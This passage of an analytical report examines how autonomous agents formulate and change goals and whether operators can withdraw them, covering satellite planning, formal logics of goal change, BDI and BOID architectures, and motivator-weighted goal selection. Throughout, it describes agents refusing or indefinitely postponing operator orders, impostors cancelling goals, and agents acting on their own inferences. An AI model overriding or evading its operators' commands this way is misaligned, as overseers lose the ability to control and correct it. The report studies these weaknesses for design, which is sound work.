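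Scientists on the ground send the satellite a list of targets, which might include Mount Etna. The satellite photographs the volcano, and the software counts the hot spots in the image and compares the total with an earlier count. If it finds fresh lava, it creates a goal to keep watching, and a planner fits another photograph into the schedule. If it finds nothing new, it doesn't transmit the image, and it may go on to the next target on the list. If it detects a flood, it can add neighbouring areas as targets to find out how far the water has spread.

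The satellite's freedom is therefore narrow. Scientists decide beforehand which places matter and which events count as interesting, and the software can only set goals to observe something. Most mistakes therefore do little harm. According to NASA's *Space Technology 6 Technology Validation Report*, cloud or heavy smoke in an image can make the flood detector fail. If the software then set an unwanted goal, the satellite would waste some time taking a useless photograph.

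A command that damaged the satellite would be far more serious, since the mission had cost over $100 million. Most of the safeguards therefore concern how the satellite pursues its goals. The software has three layers. The planner works over tens of minutes and keeps the schedule within limits such as the available power. A second program turns the schedule into detailed commands over a few seconds. The third layer is the satellite's original flight software, which has its own protection against faults. The engineers repeated the safety constraints in every layer where they could. The flight software receives the second program's commands at the same level as commands from the ground, so that program has no special way around the fault protection. It also runs on the data recorder's processor instead of the main computer.

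NASA first tested the software in 20 flight experiments, five of each of four types. Only one type involved a new goal. In those experiments, the satellite took an image and then chose a new target. NASA reports that the system performed as expected, and made it the satellite's primary system for mission planning and control in November 2004. By August 2005 the system had carried out more than 3,000 further observations, and NASA was adapting the technology for its Mars rovers and a Mars orbiter. The mission's annual operating cost fell from $3.6 million to $1.6 million, and NASA attributes about half of the saving to the software.

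This record is much longer than that of any underwater vehicle or simulated wingman, and it comes from real operations. It is good evidence that a spacecraft can safely pursue goals it formulated itself, at least when those goals are all of one harmless kind. It is weaker evidence about how well the satellite chose, because many of the 3,000 observations followed the list from the ground, and the total does not separate the new goals that scientists welcomed from those they would have rejected.

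### Counting unwanted changes

All these tests measured how well the mission went: whether the vehicle escaped the hostile ship, how many engagements the wingmen won, how much reward the survey earned, and how many observations the satellite made. None measured how often an agent changed to a goal its operator would have refused. The neutral sea trials, which recorded no unnecessary retreats, came closest because such a retreat would have counted as a failure.

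A proper count would need a record of what the agent knew at each decision, including the decisions to keep the old goal. Operators who did not know what the agent had done or how the mission had ended would then review those records and say which goal they would have chosen. Their review matters because a bad change can turn out well by luck, as with the wingman that deserts a damaged aircraft and wins. The researchers collected neither the records nor the operators' judgments.

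The count would also have to cover many decisions. Wilson and Aha's simulated vehicles reconsidered their goals at least every three minutes. At that rate, a vehicle out of contact for two weeks would make at least 6,720 decisions, and if only one in a thousand led to an unwanted change, its operator could expect about seven of them. Thirty-one short trials could easily miss an error that rare. In most of the trials, the agent's mistakes would also have lasted minutes, whereas a vehicle that adopts the wrong goal on the second day of a two-week mission may pursue it until somebody can call it back.

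## What if only the person who set a goal can withdraw it?

The designer of a vehicle has to decide who may call it back if it adopts the wrong goal. *Goal Change* (Shapiro, Lespérance and Levesque, 2005) gives a strict answer. Its agent adopts a goal when somebody requests it, provided that it has no conflicting goal, and keeps the goal until the same person cancels the request. The agent never proposes a change and cannot drop a goal by itself. The rule restricts who may trigger a change in the output of β, the function that returns the agent's next goal.

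Shapiro and colleagues state the rule as logical axioms and prove theorems about any agent that obeys them, but nobody ran it as a program on a vehicle.

### What a request and a cancellation do

The axioms use the situation calculus, a logical language for describing how actions change the world. A situation is a possible state of the world with a history of the actions that led to it, and do(a, s) is the situation that results from doing action a in situation s. Requests and cancellations are also actions, so the history includes them.

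Write W(s) for the set of futures that are acceptable to the agent in situation s. The agent has the goal ψ if ψ comes true in every acceptable future that its knowledge leaves open. When somebody requests ψ, the agent strikes out the futures in which ψ fails:

W(do(request ψ, s)) = the futures in W(s) in which ψ comes true

The one exception is that the request has no effect if the agent already has the goal that ψ should not come true. When the requester cancels, the agent puts back into W every future that was acceptable just before the original request and that no request accepted since then has ruled out.

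Suppose an operator asks an underwater vehicle to survey a region, then asks it to return to base immediately, then cancels the survey. The vehicle can't do both, so there are three kinds of future: it surveys (S), returns immediately (R), or does neither (N).

1. Before any message, W = {S, R, N} and the vehicle has neither goal.
2. The operator requests the survey. W shrinks to {S}, and the vehicle has the goal of surveying.
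3. The operator requests the return. The vehicle doesn't return at once in the only future left, so not returning already counts as one of its goals. The request has no effect, and W is still {S}.
4. The operator cancels the survey. R and N were acceptable before the survey request, and the vehicle has accepted nothing since, so both come back. W = {S, R, N}, and the vehicle has neither goal again.

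The operator might reasonably expect the vehicle to be on its way home by now, but it isn't. The same three messages in another order would have brought it back:

| Order of messages | Goal after the first | After the second | After the third |
|---|---|---|---|
| survey, return, cancel survey | survey | survey | none |
| survey, cancel survey, return | survey | none | return |
| return, survey, cancel survey | return | return | return |

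Shapiro and colleagues explain a cancellation as working out what the agent would find acceptable if the request had never been made. By that description, the vehicle should also return in the top row, since without the survey nothing would have conflicted with the order to come home. But their formal rule depends on what the agent did at the time, and the vehicle refused the order. The operator therefore has to send it again, and will know to do so only if the vehicle reported the refusal. In Shapiro and colleagues' own example, which is about meetings, the agents do report whether they have accepted a request.

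The formal rule has a stranger consequence when requests are compatible. Suppose the vehicle accepts the operator's request for a survey, then one for a water sample, and the operator later cancels both. Cancelling the sample restores only futures that were acceptable just before the vehicle accepted that request, and all of those include the survey. Cancelling the survey does not restore any future that the sample request ruled out, even if the operator has withdrawn that request too. Futures with neither a survey nor a sample therefore never become acceptable again, so the vehicle still has the goal of doing at least one of the two cancelled tasks.

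The theorem about cancellation doesn't cover this case, because it assumes that nobody makes or cancels any others between a request and its cancellation. Shapiro and colleagues say their treatment of cancellation needs more work. According to Shapiro and Brewka's *Dynamic Interactions Between Goals and Beliefs* (2007), the longer version of the logic, *Goal Change in the Situation Calculus* (Shapiro, Lespérance and Levesque, 2007), uses a register of outstanding requests. A future is acceptable if no request on the register rules it out, and cancelling a request deletes its entry, so the request has no further effect.

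### Goals that lapse when they seem impossible

Under the original rule, the vehicle must keep a goal even when it knows it can't achieve it. If its sonar fails permanently, a future is still acceptable only if the survey gets finished, and the vehicle knows that can't happen. Its goals then become inconsistent, as Khan and Lespérance (2010) point out in *A Logical Framework for Prioritized Goal Change*. The vehicle's goals are whatever is true in every future that is both acceptable and possible. When there are no such futures, every statement is trivially true in all of them, so the vehicle counts as having every goal and its opposite. Any new request then conflicts with an existing goal, so the vehicle would refuse an order to come home until the operator cancelled the survey.

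Shapiro and Brewka amend the logic to prevent this. Their agent keeps all outstanding requests on record, including ones that conflict, and ranks them by priority. It works down the list from the top and adopts each request that it believes it can fulfil together with those it has already adopted. Because it does this afresh in every situation, a goal lapses when the agent believes it impossible, and the agent may readopt the goal if it learns otherwise. (It won't if a more important request now stands in the way.)

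This also settles the survey example. The instruction to return stays on record while the survey blocks it, and takes effect when the operator cancels the survey. The vehicle now ends up heading home in all three message sequences. Its behavior in the meantime depends on which request has the higher priority.

The drawback is that some authority passes back to the agent, because the operator decides what is on the list but the agent's beliefs determine which items it pursues. Suppose the vehicle's list contains, in order of priority, returning (4 hours of battery power), the survey (6 hours) and the water sample (3 hours). With 10 hours left, the vehicle adopts the return and the survey and leaves out the sample. If the gauge falls to 9 hours, the survey no longer fits alongside the return, so the vehicle drops it and adopts the sample. If the gauge turns out to have been wrong, the vehicle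 drops the sample and adopts the survey again. It has then changed its goals twice without a message from anyone.

Each of the three tasks in this example is possible on its own. This is why Shapiro and Brewka check goals as a set, while most earlier logics checked them one at a time.

One of their theorems states that an agent doesn't have the goal of eventually achieving something it believes can never happen. This holds even if the belief is false and the agent tells no one. A faulty gauge, or anyone able to fool the gauge, can therefore suspend a goal as effectively as the operator can. The damage is limited because the request stays on record and correcting the belief can revive the goal, but a vehicle that never discovers its mistake will never revive it.

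### Commitment without a requester

Letting beliefs end a goal was an old idea by then. In work on belief-desire-intention (BDI) agents, the usual question was how stubbornly an agent should hold to an intention, and the resulting rules don't mention a requester. The best-known rules build on Cohen and Levesque's *Intention is Choice with Commitment* (1990), which defines an intention as a kind of persistent goal. The agent drops such a goal only when it believes it has achieved the goal or never can. In a looser version, the agent holds the goal relative to a reason, and may also drop the goal when it believes the reason no longer holds.

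Rao and Georgeff (1991), in *Modeling Rational Agents within a BDI-Architecture*, define three commitment strategies instead. Each has the form "keep the intention until some condition holds". For a single-minded agent that intends φ, the condition is

BEL(φ) or not BEL(φ is still possible)

where BEL means that the agent believes what is in the brackets. A blind agent has only BEL(φ), so nothing but apparent success releases it. An open-minded agent may also stop when φ is no longer among its goals.

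| Rule | What can end the goal, apart from believed success | What an operator could do to end it |
|---|---|---|
| Persistent | the belief that it is impossible | make it impossible, and let the agent find out |
| Persistent, relative to a reason | also the belief that the reason has gone | remove the reason, and tell the agent |
| Blind | nothing | nothing, short of convincing the agent that it has succeeded |
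| Single-minded | no longer believing that it is possible | give the agent grounds for doubt |
| Open-minded | no longer having it as a goal | change the agent's goals, if the design allows it |

An honest operator thus cannot simply stop a blind, single-minded or plainly persistent agent by saying "I have changed my mind". Goals held relative to a reason come closest to the request rule, because the reason can be that somebody else wants the thing done. Cohen and Levesque use this to give a preliminary account of commitments between agents. If the vehicle surveys the seabed because the operator wants a survey, a cancellation works by changing what the vehicle believes about the operator, so it fails if the vehicle doesn't believe the message. The vehicle could also stop without any message, for example if it learned that the convoy had taken another route and inferred that nobody needed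 the survey. That may be what the operator would have wanted, but the vehicle would be acting on its own inference.

A single-minded agent may also drop a goal sooner than one that follows Shapiro and Brewka's rule. It may stop once it no longer believes that success is possible, while an agent under their rule keeps a goal as long as its beliefs leave at least one way to achieve it alongside its more important goals. For example, a single-minded vehicle that doesn't know whether ice has closed the channel may give up because of that doubt alone.

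Rao and Georgeff also mention a mixed agent, which is open-minded about its ends but single-minded about the means to them. It may change its goals but won't reconsider a method once it has chosen one. Most operators would want an agent that can change its methods but not its goals.

Rao and Georgeff's theorems can make stubbornness seem more effective than it is. They prove that a blind agent will eventually believe it has succeeded, but the proof relies on another axiom, that no agent keeps an intention for ever. If the agent must eventually give up its intention, and may do so only when it believes it has succeeded, then it must eventually believe that. A vehicle with a broken sonar and a survey it can't finish would violate one axiom or the other. The corresponding results for the other two strategies require the agent to keep believing that success is possible, or to keep the goal, and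 Rao and Georgeff concede that an agent in the real world can't ensure either. According to Leask's thesis *GROVE*, Munindar Singh raised a similar objection to Cohen and Levesque's account, that an agent may believe a goal is possible, try as often as it likes and still not achieve it.

Leask reports experiments in which Kinny and Georgeff varied how committed agents were to their intentions and how fast their environments changed. Agents that dropped impossible intentions at once did better than blindly committed ones in most cases, and the most effective agents reconsidered when certain changes occurred around them. This is a reason to let an agent's beliefs affect whether it drops a goal. But the experiments measured how effective the agents were, and an agent can be effective at something its operator no longer wants.

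### Goals that wait their turn

Khan and Lespérance keep the ranked list but make the ranking strict, with one goal at each level and level 0 at the top. The agent starts from the futures it considers possible and goes down the levels. At each level it keeps only the futures that also satisfy that level's goal. If none would be left, it skips the level and marks the goal as inactive. The agent pursues only the active goals, but inactive goals stay on the list.

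In their example, an agent wants always to be rich (level 0), to get a PhD at some point (level 1) and always to be happy (level 2). She knows that the PhD is incompatible with being rich and also with being happy, so she pursues wealth and happiness, and the PhD goal is inactive. Then she goes bankrupt and wealth becomes impossible. This makes the PhD goal active, which makes the happiness goal inactive. She stops pursuing happiness, although it is still possible and she never decided to drop it.

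A strict ranking removes an oddity that Khan and Lespérance found in Shapiro and Brewka's logic. In that logic, when two conflicting requests have equal priority, nothing determines which the agent should prefer, so it can switch from one to the other after an unrelated action. An operator trying to predict what a vehicle will do is better off with a fixed order, even an inconvenient one.

Keeping inactive goals is convenient if the operator still wants them, but the agent may later act on one that everyone has forgotten. For example, a vehicle might be given an errand on the first day, be blocked by something more important, and set off two weeks later when the obstacle disappears. Somebody has to remove the errand explicitly to prevent this. Khan and Lespérance provide the action drop(φ) for this, which clears every level whose goal implies φ. They suggest storing a subgoal together with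 its parent, so that dropping a delivery would also drop the stop for fuel.

Dropping a goal doesn't always stop the agent from pursuing it, though. Khan and Lespérance prove that φ disappears from its level on the list unless it has become inevitable, but note that the remaining goals may still entail it. If an operator withdraws "surface at noon" but the vehicle still has to send a noon report by radio, it will surface at noon anyway. That is sensible, but the operator needs to know which goals depend on one another for a withdrawal to have the intended effect.

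### Who counts as the requester?

In the logic of Shapiro and colleagues, only the requester can cancel a request. This protects whoever asks first, who may not be the agent's owner. Anyone may make a request at any time, and the owner has no precedence. If a passing ship asks the vehicle to stay where it is and the vehicle agrees, the owner can't cancel that request, and the owner's order to survey somewhere else has no effect. Shapiro and colleagues recognise that an owner's request ought to prevail, but leave that to later work.

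Their example of scheduling meetings has the same problem. A program that organises a meeting asks each participant's personal agent to adopt the goal that its owner attend. The personal agents accept, without involving their owners, unless they have already scheduled something that conflicts. If any agent declines, the organiser cancels the request to everybody. Once a personal agent has accepted, its owner can't get out of the meeting by telling it to drop the goal, because only the organiser can cancel. The assistants called Friday, which cancelled their users' meetings by mistake, had too much freedom to drop a goal, whereas here neither the agent nor its owner has any.

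Ranking requests by who made them would help, and Shapiro and Brewka mention this as a use for their priorities, but the agent would have to know who is speaking. In the original logic, the requester's name is part of the message and the axioms take it as given, so an impostor who could send messages in the operator's name could cancel any of the operator's goals. Shapiro and Brewka's text reserves cancellation for the requester, but their axiom deletes a request when anyone cancels it because, to keep the notation simple, they leave out the conditions on who can perform which action. In Khan and Lespérance's logic, the actions for adopting and dropping a goal don't specify a requester. Both of these logics handle beliefs and priorities better than the original, but neither ensures that only the requester can cancel.

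The original logic also assumes that every agent knows of every action, including messages, as soon as it happens. This means a cancellation can't get lost or arrive late, which is a large assumption for a vehicle that may be out of contact for weeks. The axioms also don't provide for a requester who retires, dies or goes off shift. A designer could name "the control room" as the requester instead of a person, so that the next shift could cancel the last shift's requests, but then anyone who gets into the control room could cancel them too.

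The axioms also assume cooperation by making the agent accept every request that doesn't conflict with its goals, and none of the theorems covers whether an agent might have reason to avoid a cancellation. De Giacomo and Lespérance (2020), in *Goal Formation through Interaction in the Situation Calculus*, build on Khan and Lespérance's logic but treat obedience as one option among many. Their agent compares its own wishes with another's proposal and may keep or discard each of four things: what both want, what only it wants, what only the other wants and what neither wants. That gives 2⁴ = 16 possible responses, including adopting the proposal entirely and ignoring it.

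Goals that the agent formulates itself don't fit the request rule, since nobody requested them. When ARTUE, the simulated ship, decided to rescue people from a sinking vessel, there was no requester who could cancel the rescue. A designer could record the agent as the requester, but then only the agent could withdraw the goal. Recording the operator as the requester of every such goal would give the operator that power. But under the original rule, the ship would have to keep pursuing the rescue until the operator cancelled it, even if another vessel had already picked everyone up.

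## Does a fixed hierarchy above the agent's goals keep it on task?

In a goal hierarchy, lower goals serve higher ones or yield to them. Designers who fix the upper levels in advance can limit the lower goals an agent chooses without foreseeing each choice. The hierarchy also covers goals that nobody requested, where a rule about who may withdraw a goal is little help.

### Trees of goals

TacAir-Soar, a 1990s program that flew simulated military aircraft, had a hierarchy of this kind. It ran on Soar, a cognitive architecture, or general design for programs that solve problems somewhat as people do. When a Soar program reaches an impasse, it creates a subgoal to resolve the impasse. Aha reports that TacAir-Soar's designers supplied a tree of goals, with doctrine at the top, then missions, then tactics. In an invented example, the doctrine might be to defend the fleet, the mission to patrol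 its northern side, and the tactic to intercept an approaching aircraft. If that aircraft turns away, the program can switch tactics and keep its mission.

TacAir-Soar has a second hierarchy, made up of rules that work from the bottom up to handle interruptions. It needs them because a pilot under missile attack can't start by consulting doctrine. But these rules can also change the agent's goals, and the tree restrains them only if somebody has ranked them against the missions. It is sensible for a rule to break off the patrol for an incoming missile, but if a similar rule does so for any unidentified aircraft, a decoy could lure the patrol away.

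A 2011 extension of ICARUS, another cognitive architecture, uses a store of general goals. According to Aha, the program nominates top-level goals from the store and keeps re-ranking them with a priority function. A single general goal, such as "help a vessel in distress", would cover ships that nobody had thought of. A designer can learn from the store what kinds of goal the agent can have, but not which one it will pursue in a given situation.

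Aha points out that a complete hierarchy would remove any need to deliberate about goals, but it would require a complete model for selecting among them, which is the same function F that cannot be written. The difficulty is mostly in selecting. A tree with three doctrines, four missions under each doctrine and five tactics under each mission has 60 tactics, which a committee could review in an afternoon. But if 20 yes-or-no facts describe the agent's situation, there are 2²⁰ possible situations, just over a million, and the model must select the right tactic for each.

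Designers therefore have to decide how much of the agent's choice of goals to fix. *Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems* (Sifakis, 2026) describes a car that can only keep to its lane as having limited autonomy, and one that can also overtake and handle intersections as having far more. The simpler car will never overtake at a bad moment, but it will also stay stuck behind a broken-down lorry until somebody takes the wheel.

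Most designers fix only the top of the hierarchy. They then need a way to settle conflicts between what the operator wants and what the agent would otherwise do. They can use strict priority, where the higher goal always takes precedence, or weighting, where a lower goal can take precedence if the reasons for it are strong enough.

### Strict priority: obligations before desires

*The BOID Architecture* (Broersen, Dastani and colleagues, 2001) adds obligations to the beliefs, desires and intentions of a BDI agent. Obligations include social norms and commitments to other people, so an operator's order would naturally count as one. Each of the four components is a set of conditional rules, such as "if I go to the conference, I should not spend too much".

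The agent starts with its observations and applies its belief rules until no more apply. It then applies one rule from the next component, returns to its beliefs to work out the consequences, and continues this way through all the components. Because it can't apply a rule whose conclusion contradicts something it has already accepted, earlier components take priority over later ones.

Four components can be ordered in 24 ways. Broersen and colleagues keep the six orders that put beliefs first, because an agent whose desires overrule its beliefs is guilty of wishful thinking. They name each order by its initials:

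| Order | Obligation or desire? | New obligation or earlier intention? |
|---|---|---|
| BOID | obligation | obligation |
| BODI | obligation | obligation |
| BIOD | obligation | intention |
| BIDO | desire | intention |
| BDOI | desire | obligation |
| BDIO | desire | intention |

An operator who expects obedience needs an agent from one of the top two rows. In the other four, the agent's desires, existing intentions, or both can override an order. Broersen and colleagues call the first three types "social", but the third can still put an existing intention ahead of an order. In their example, someone who intends to go to the cinema and then acquires an obligation to visit his mother goes to the cinema, unless he reconsiders his intentions. A BIOD vehicle would likewise finish its planned survey before obeying an order to come home.

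In this architecture, strict priority overrides a desire only where it conflicts with something higher. In one worked example, an agent going to a conference ought to keep the cost down but would like a good hotel, and the secretary has already booked an expensive flight. An agent that puts obligations before desires takes a cheap hotel, while one that puts desires first takes the good hotel. If the flight had been cheap, both agents could have taken the good hotel, because it would not have conflicted with the obligation.

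The order of the components can't settle a conflict between two obligations. Broersen and colleagues borrow a case in which Al owes a task to Bob and an incompatible task to Chris, and must warn Bob if he won't do Bob's task. That task may be trivial, but failing to warn Bob would ruin Al's reputation, so Al has to work out everything that follows from each choice before he commits. The full version of BOID constructs these alternatives and leaves the choice to a separate component. Broersen and colleagues suggest several ways to choose, including at random, and concede that they all have drawbacks. A vehicle given two incompatible orders by its operator would be in the same position as Al. Khan and Lespérance's logic avoids the problem by allowing exactly one goal at each level, but somebody has to rank every goal against every other.

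Broersen and colleagues wrote a prototype in the programming language Prolog and ran it on their own examples. This usefully checks that the rules produce the intended behaviour, but the examples are a few lines long and no agent had to act on the results. *BOID* (Pandžić, Broersen and Aarts, 2022) describes a later version of the architecture, which is part of a project to make explicit how an agent reasons when it adopts future goals and sets priorities among them. An operator could use a record of that reasoning to see which obligation had overruled what.

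### Weighting: three motivators and a score

To do without ARTUE's handwritten rules, the Naval Research Laboratory group built M-ARTUE, short for Motivated ARTUE. It chooses goals using motivators, which are built-in standing desires that score candidate goals:

- The social motivator favours goals that come from the operator or from teammates.
- The opportunity motivator favours saving and gathering resources, and keeping many actions available.
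- The exploration motivator favours states that the agent has not visited before.

Each motivator m has an urgency, uₘ, which measures how much the agent needs to satisfy it now. It also has a fitness function, fₘ, which measures how well the plan for a goal g would satisfy it, judging by the states the agent expects to pass through. The agent picks the goal with the highest total:

score(g) = Σ uₘ × fₘ(g), summed over the three motivators

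Suppose a rover is low on fuel. The operator has sent it to a crater, and it is considering a refuelling trip instead. With invented numbers:

| | Social | Opportunity | Exploration | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Urgency | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.2 | |
| Fitness of the crater trip | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.30 + 0.16 + 0.06 = 0.52 |
| Fitness of refuelling | 0 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 + 0.72 + 0.02 = 0.74 |

The rover goes for fuel. Social urgency rises the longer the rover goes without achieving any of the operator's goals. The crater trip scores u_social + 0.22, so it beats refuelling's 0.74 once social urgency passes 0.52. (This matches the trip's first score only by coincidence.) The rover may not need to wait that long, because refuelling should reduce the urgency of the opportunity motivator. If that urgency falls to 0.1, the crater trip scores 0.38 and another refuelling trip only 0.11.

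Strict priority would send the rover to the crater every time. Often the two methods would produce the same behaviour, because a planner that detects too little fuel for the trip will add a fuel stop as a subgoal. They differ when the tank holds just enough fuel to reach the crater, where the strict rover is then stranded and unable to carry out the next order. Whether that is a mistake depends on how much the operator values this trip compared with later ones.

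Can a weighted agent put off its operator for ever? For this pair of goals, the crater trip wins whenever

u_social > 0.7 × u_opportunity − 0.2 × u_exploration

If no urgency can exceed 1, the right-hand side is never more than 0.7. Suppose social urgency starts at 0.3 and rises by 0.05 an hour. The operator then waits at most about eight hours, even if the rover finds no fuel and its urgency about resources reaches the maximum. A designer could calculate this limit in advance and tell the operator.

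The limit depends on the fitness values, though. If a self-chosen goal has a fitness of 1 for both opportunity and exploration, and the operator's goal has 0 for both, the operator's goal wins only if social urgency exceeds the other two urgencies combined. Exploration urgency is designed to decline with time, but if opportunity urgency stays at 1, social urgency can at most equal their sum, and only once exploration urgency reaches zero. The operator might therefore wait indefinitely. To rule this out, a designer would have to let social urgency grow without limit, which amounts to giving the operator strict priority after a delay.

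The social motivator also doesn't distinguish important operator goals from minor ones. Its fitness is high for any plan that achieves an operator's goal, and its urgency grows only while the agent achieves none. If each success lowers the urgency, a rover could photograph a nearby rock whenever urgency rose and keep postponing a more important assignment. Weighting the operator's individual goals would help, but somebody would have to set the weights.

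The group tested M-ARTUE in a simulation of Mars, where it had to move as many as three rovers to assigned destinations within a fixed number of actions. The three difficulty levels added progressively more hazards. M-ARTUE performed about as well as ARTUE, although nobody had written goal-selection rules for it. This result bears more directly on the operator's interests than the air-combat results do, because the destinations were the operator's goals and a rover that spent its actions exploring risked never arriving. Still, the number of arrivals doesn't show how often a rover put off a destination, or whether strict priority would have done better.

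The group later planned to add a motivator for earning the operator's trust. Under M-ARTUE's formula, this motivator would be one more term in the sum, so the others could outweigh it.

### One objective at the top

Paredes and Ruml, in *Goal Reasoning as Multilevel Planning* (2017), argue that an apparent change of goal is often ordinary planning towards a fixed higher objective. McKenney and Ruml later made a similar case with their navy ship. Paredes and Ruml's example is Harvester World, a small grid on which a harvester looks for food and carries it to a base. Each delivery earns 50 points. The scoring deducts 1 point for each move the harvester makes and each cell an accompanying defender crosses, and 10 for sharing a cell with an enemy. The planner chooses each action much as the navy ship's did, by averaging over sampled versions of what it can't see.

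In one run the harvester was heading for food at position 7 when it found food at position 4, and it took that home instead. In another, it found that obstacles blocked the way to one of two pieces of food, so it gave up on that piece and fetched the other. In ten further runs it had to search for hidden food with an unseen enemy present. Paredes and Ruml describe one of these, in which it brought the defender along before it had seen the enemy, and they report similar behaviour in the rest. The harvester's objective throughout was to maximise points, though an observer might say that it had dropped one goal for another.

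These tests are very small. Two of the three situations had a single run each, and no goal-reasoning agent played in the same world for comparison. Paredes and Ruml don't claim that one planner could handle the problems of a battalion commander. For those they propose several planners at different levels of abstraction, and they sketch three ways to connect them:

1. Each action in the high-level plan, such as "rescue survivors", becomes a goal for the planner below.
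2. The high-level plan marks out a tunnel of permitted situations, and the lower planner may not look outside it.
3. The high-level plan supplies estimates of which situations are promising, and the lower planner may depart from it when it finds something better.

Paredes and Ruml describe these as ways to reduce search, and they call the proposal speculative. The approaches would limit an agent to very different degrees. Handing down goals fixes what the lower planner must achieve but leaves the method open. A tunnel also restricts the method, so it works like strict priority. Estimates only influence the lower planner, much as M-ARTUE's weights do. Paredes and Ruml class their own Harvester World planner with this last type, which is the loosest, so they have not tested the stricter ones.

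If they are right, the agent never changes its highest objective. But that objective belongs to the designers, and the goal that the operator assigned may sit well below it. Suppose the operator had ordered the harvester to fetch a particular piece of food. If a delivery earns 50 points and each move subtracts 1, a round trip of more than 50 moves loses points. So if a blocked path made the trip that long, the planner would abandon the operator's order while still pursuing the designers' objective.

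The bound is then only as good as the objective. In Harvester World, a detour of more than ten extra moves loses more points than spending one step in the same cell as an enemy, so the harvester scores higher by taking the hit. This is reasonable if the enemy does only cosmetic damage. If the harvester has a crew, setting the penalty at 10 is a serious error, and a better planner would just act on that error more consistently.

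Paredes and Ruml believe that a high-level planner could also reason about abstract aims such as keeping friends safe, by imagining unseen adversaries and sending out patrols. Such an aim covers many surprises that a list of point values would miss, but it would also allow the planner to keep its friends safe by never letting a ship leave port. To prevent that, somebody would have to say how much a delivery is worth compared with a given risk to the crew, which means assigning point values again.

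### A fixed mission with changeable goals

Two designs from 2026 separate a lasting mission from the goals that serve it. Sifakis defines an agent's mission as its reason for being and says that goals can be added or modified while the mission stays the same. A self-driving car, for example, has one mission but pursues different goals on a motorway and in a city centre. He also distinguishes invariant goals, such as avoiding collisions, which the car must always respect, from transient goals, such as parking, which it can set aside once it has achieved them.

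The distinction between mission and goals is hard to use as a bound, though it matches how people talk about work. Sifakis also says that a set of goals defines the mission. If goals can change while the mission stays the same, a designer needs a test for whether a new goal still belongs to the mission, and the car example doesn't provide one. Driving to a different destination to help at an accident might be within the mission or a departure from it. The framework is conceptual and no experiment supports it, and Sifakis stresses the large gap between such visions of autonomy and what engineers can now build.

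A proposal from July 2026 is more specific. Yang (2026), in *Self-Aware Recursively Self-Improving Agents for Personal Singularity*, describes language-model agents that improve their own skills and methods under an owner's control. Each has a signed stack of goals:

- G₀, a safety constitution that never changes
- G₁, the agent's founding mission
- G₂, the owner's goal
- G₃, an objective for improving itself, which the agent derives from experience
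- G₄, the current task

Lower layers may narrow higher ones but may not override them. When the owner has set no new goal, the agent may adopt a subgoal of its own if the change stays inside the "goal envelope", adds no permissions, is reversible, and has a measurable test of success and a limit on time or budget. It needs the owner's approval to change the founding mission, the privacy policy, the intended users, the ceiling on its autonomy or its effects on the outside world. When idle, it may, for example, test itself, replay failed tasks or tidy its memory. Separate software that the agent can't modify enforces the permissions and keeps the records.

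In the strict sense of "narrow", one goal narrows another if every way of achieving it also achieves the other. Surveying a region by sonar narrows surveying the region. This would be a strong bound, because an agent could narrow its goal a hundred times and achieving the last version would still achieve the original. But it would rule out ordinary subgoals, since buying fuel doesn't deliver any cargo. Yang allows subgoals, so the rule must use a looser sense, in which a lower goal only has to serve the higher one. Someone or something then has to judge whether it does. Software could check most of Yang's conditions for a new subgoal, such as whether it adds permissions or exceeds a budget. But deciding whether the subgoal stays inside the envelope takes the same kind of judgement as interpreting Sifakis's mission. A signature on the stack protects its wording but doesn't determine how a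 language model interprets it.

The order of the two lowest layers is also odd. Read literally, it means the current task cannot override the improvement objective, even if the owner just assigned the task and the agent set the objective itself. Elsewhere Yang lists the same goals with the task before the improvement objective, which most owners would prefer.

Yang reports no implementation, so there is no evidence yet of how often such an agent would refuse useful goals or accept bad ones. ARTUE's rescue is an example of a useful goal it might refuse. The rescue doesn't narrow the delivery goal, and it affects the outside world, so the ship would have to ask its owner first. Yang's enforcement software refuses by default when a rule is missing. If the owner didn't answer and neither the constitution nor the mission provided for rescue, the ship would carry on with its delivery.

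## How far can a fixed list of permitted changes carry a goal?

Deciding whether a new goal still serves a mission often takes judgement, but a short program can check whether an agent has changed its goal in one of a few permitted ways. A designer can therefore restrict how the agent may change a goal instead of which goals it may have, for example by letting it only widen a goal or lower the amount required. Each change is then small, but an agent can make many of them, so the value of the list depends on which goals a long series of them can reach.

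The operations come from research on planning. Planners traditionally responded to new information about the world by refining their plans. In *Goal Transformations in Continuous Planning*, Cox and Veloso (1998) argued that planners often need to change their goals too. Their taxonomy of goal transformations covers operations that turn one goal into another, add a goal, or remove one. Their planner chose suitable transformations by itself when the available resources changed.

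In *Mixed-Initiative Goal Manipulation* (2007), Cox and Zhang let people choose how to change goals by shifting them along various dimensions on a visual display. Many users did better this way than when they treated planning as a search. By 2017, Cox's group had returned the choice to the agent and built the goal transformations into MIDCA, a cognitive architecture with one layer that acts on the world and another that monitors the program's own reasoning.

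### The set of transformations

The group writes Δ for the set of transformations available to an agent. Each one has a name, a parameter (the goal it applies to), some preconditions and a result. For example, this is how generalisation works in a world of toy blocks:

- Parameter: stable-on(A, B), meaning that block A sits on block B and mortar joins them
- Preconditions: "stable-on" has a parent in the designers' tree of classes, and the agent is short of resources for the goal
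- Result: on(A, B), meaning that A sits on B, with or without mortar

To change a goal g, the agent goes through Δ, collects every transformation whose preconditions hold, and applies them one after another:

g′ = δₙ(… δ₂(δ₁(g)))

The function β then returns g′ as the agent's next goal. These invented examples for an underwater vehicle show the main transformations:

| Transformation | What it does | Example |
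|---|---|---|
| Generalisation | moves up a tree of classes | "track a patrol boat" becomes "track a naval vessel" |
| Specialisation | moves down the tree | "track a naval vessel" becomes "track a submarine" |
| Erosion | moves down a scale | "survey the whole region" becomes "survey 80% of it" |
| Substitution | swaps a goal for an equivalent one | "leave neither half unsurveyed" becomes "survey both halves" |
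| Retraction | deletes a goal | the vehicle drops the water sample |
| Insertion | adds a goal | the vehicle decides to help a sinking ship |
| Identity | changes nothing | the vehicle carries on with its survey |

(The group uses separate names, abstraction and concretion, for moves that change the object of a goal, such as the boat, rather than the relation. Both kinds of move follow a tree, so "generalisation" and "specialisation" can cover both.)

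Cox's group built Δ to make agents perform better, not to restrain them. In one of the group's examples, an agent's goal is to secure a town centre, but the battle moves to an adjacent location, so even a correct plan for the old goal is useless. Kondrakunta, Gogineni and Cox (2022) say in *Agent Goal Management Using Goal Operations* that an autonomous system should not have to wait for a human to supply new goals when events go wrong.

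The group advised caution because an agent could retract all its goals, after which an empty plan would satisfy everything that was left. But it left the question of when to change a goal rather than a plan to later research. A designer who uses Δ as a bound is using it for a purpose it was not designed for.

### Towers with too little mortar

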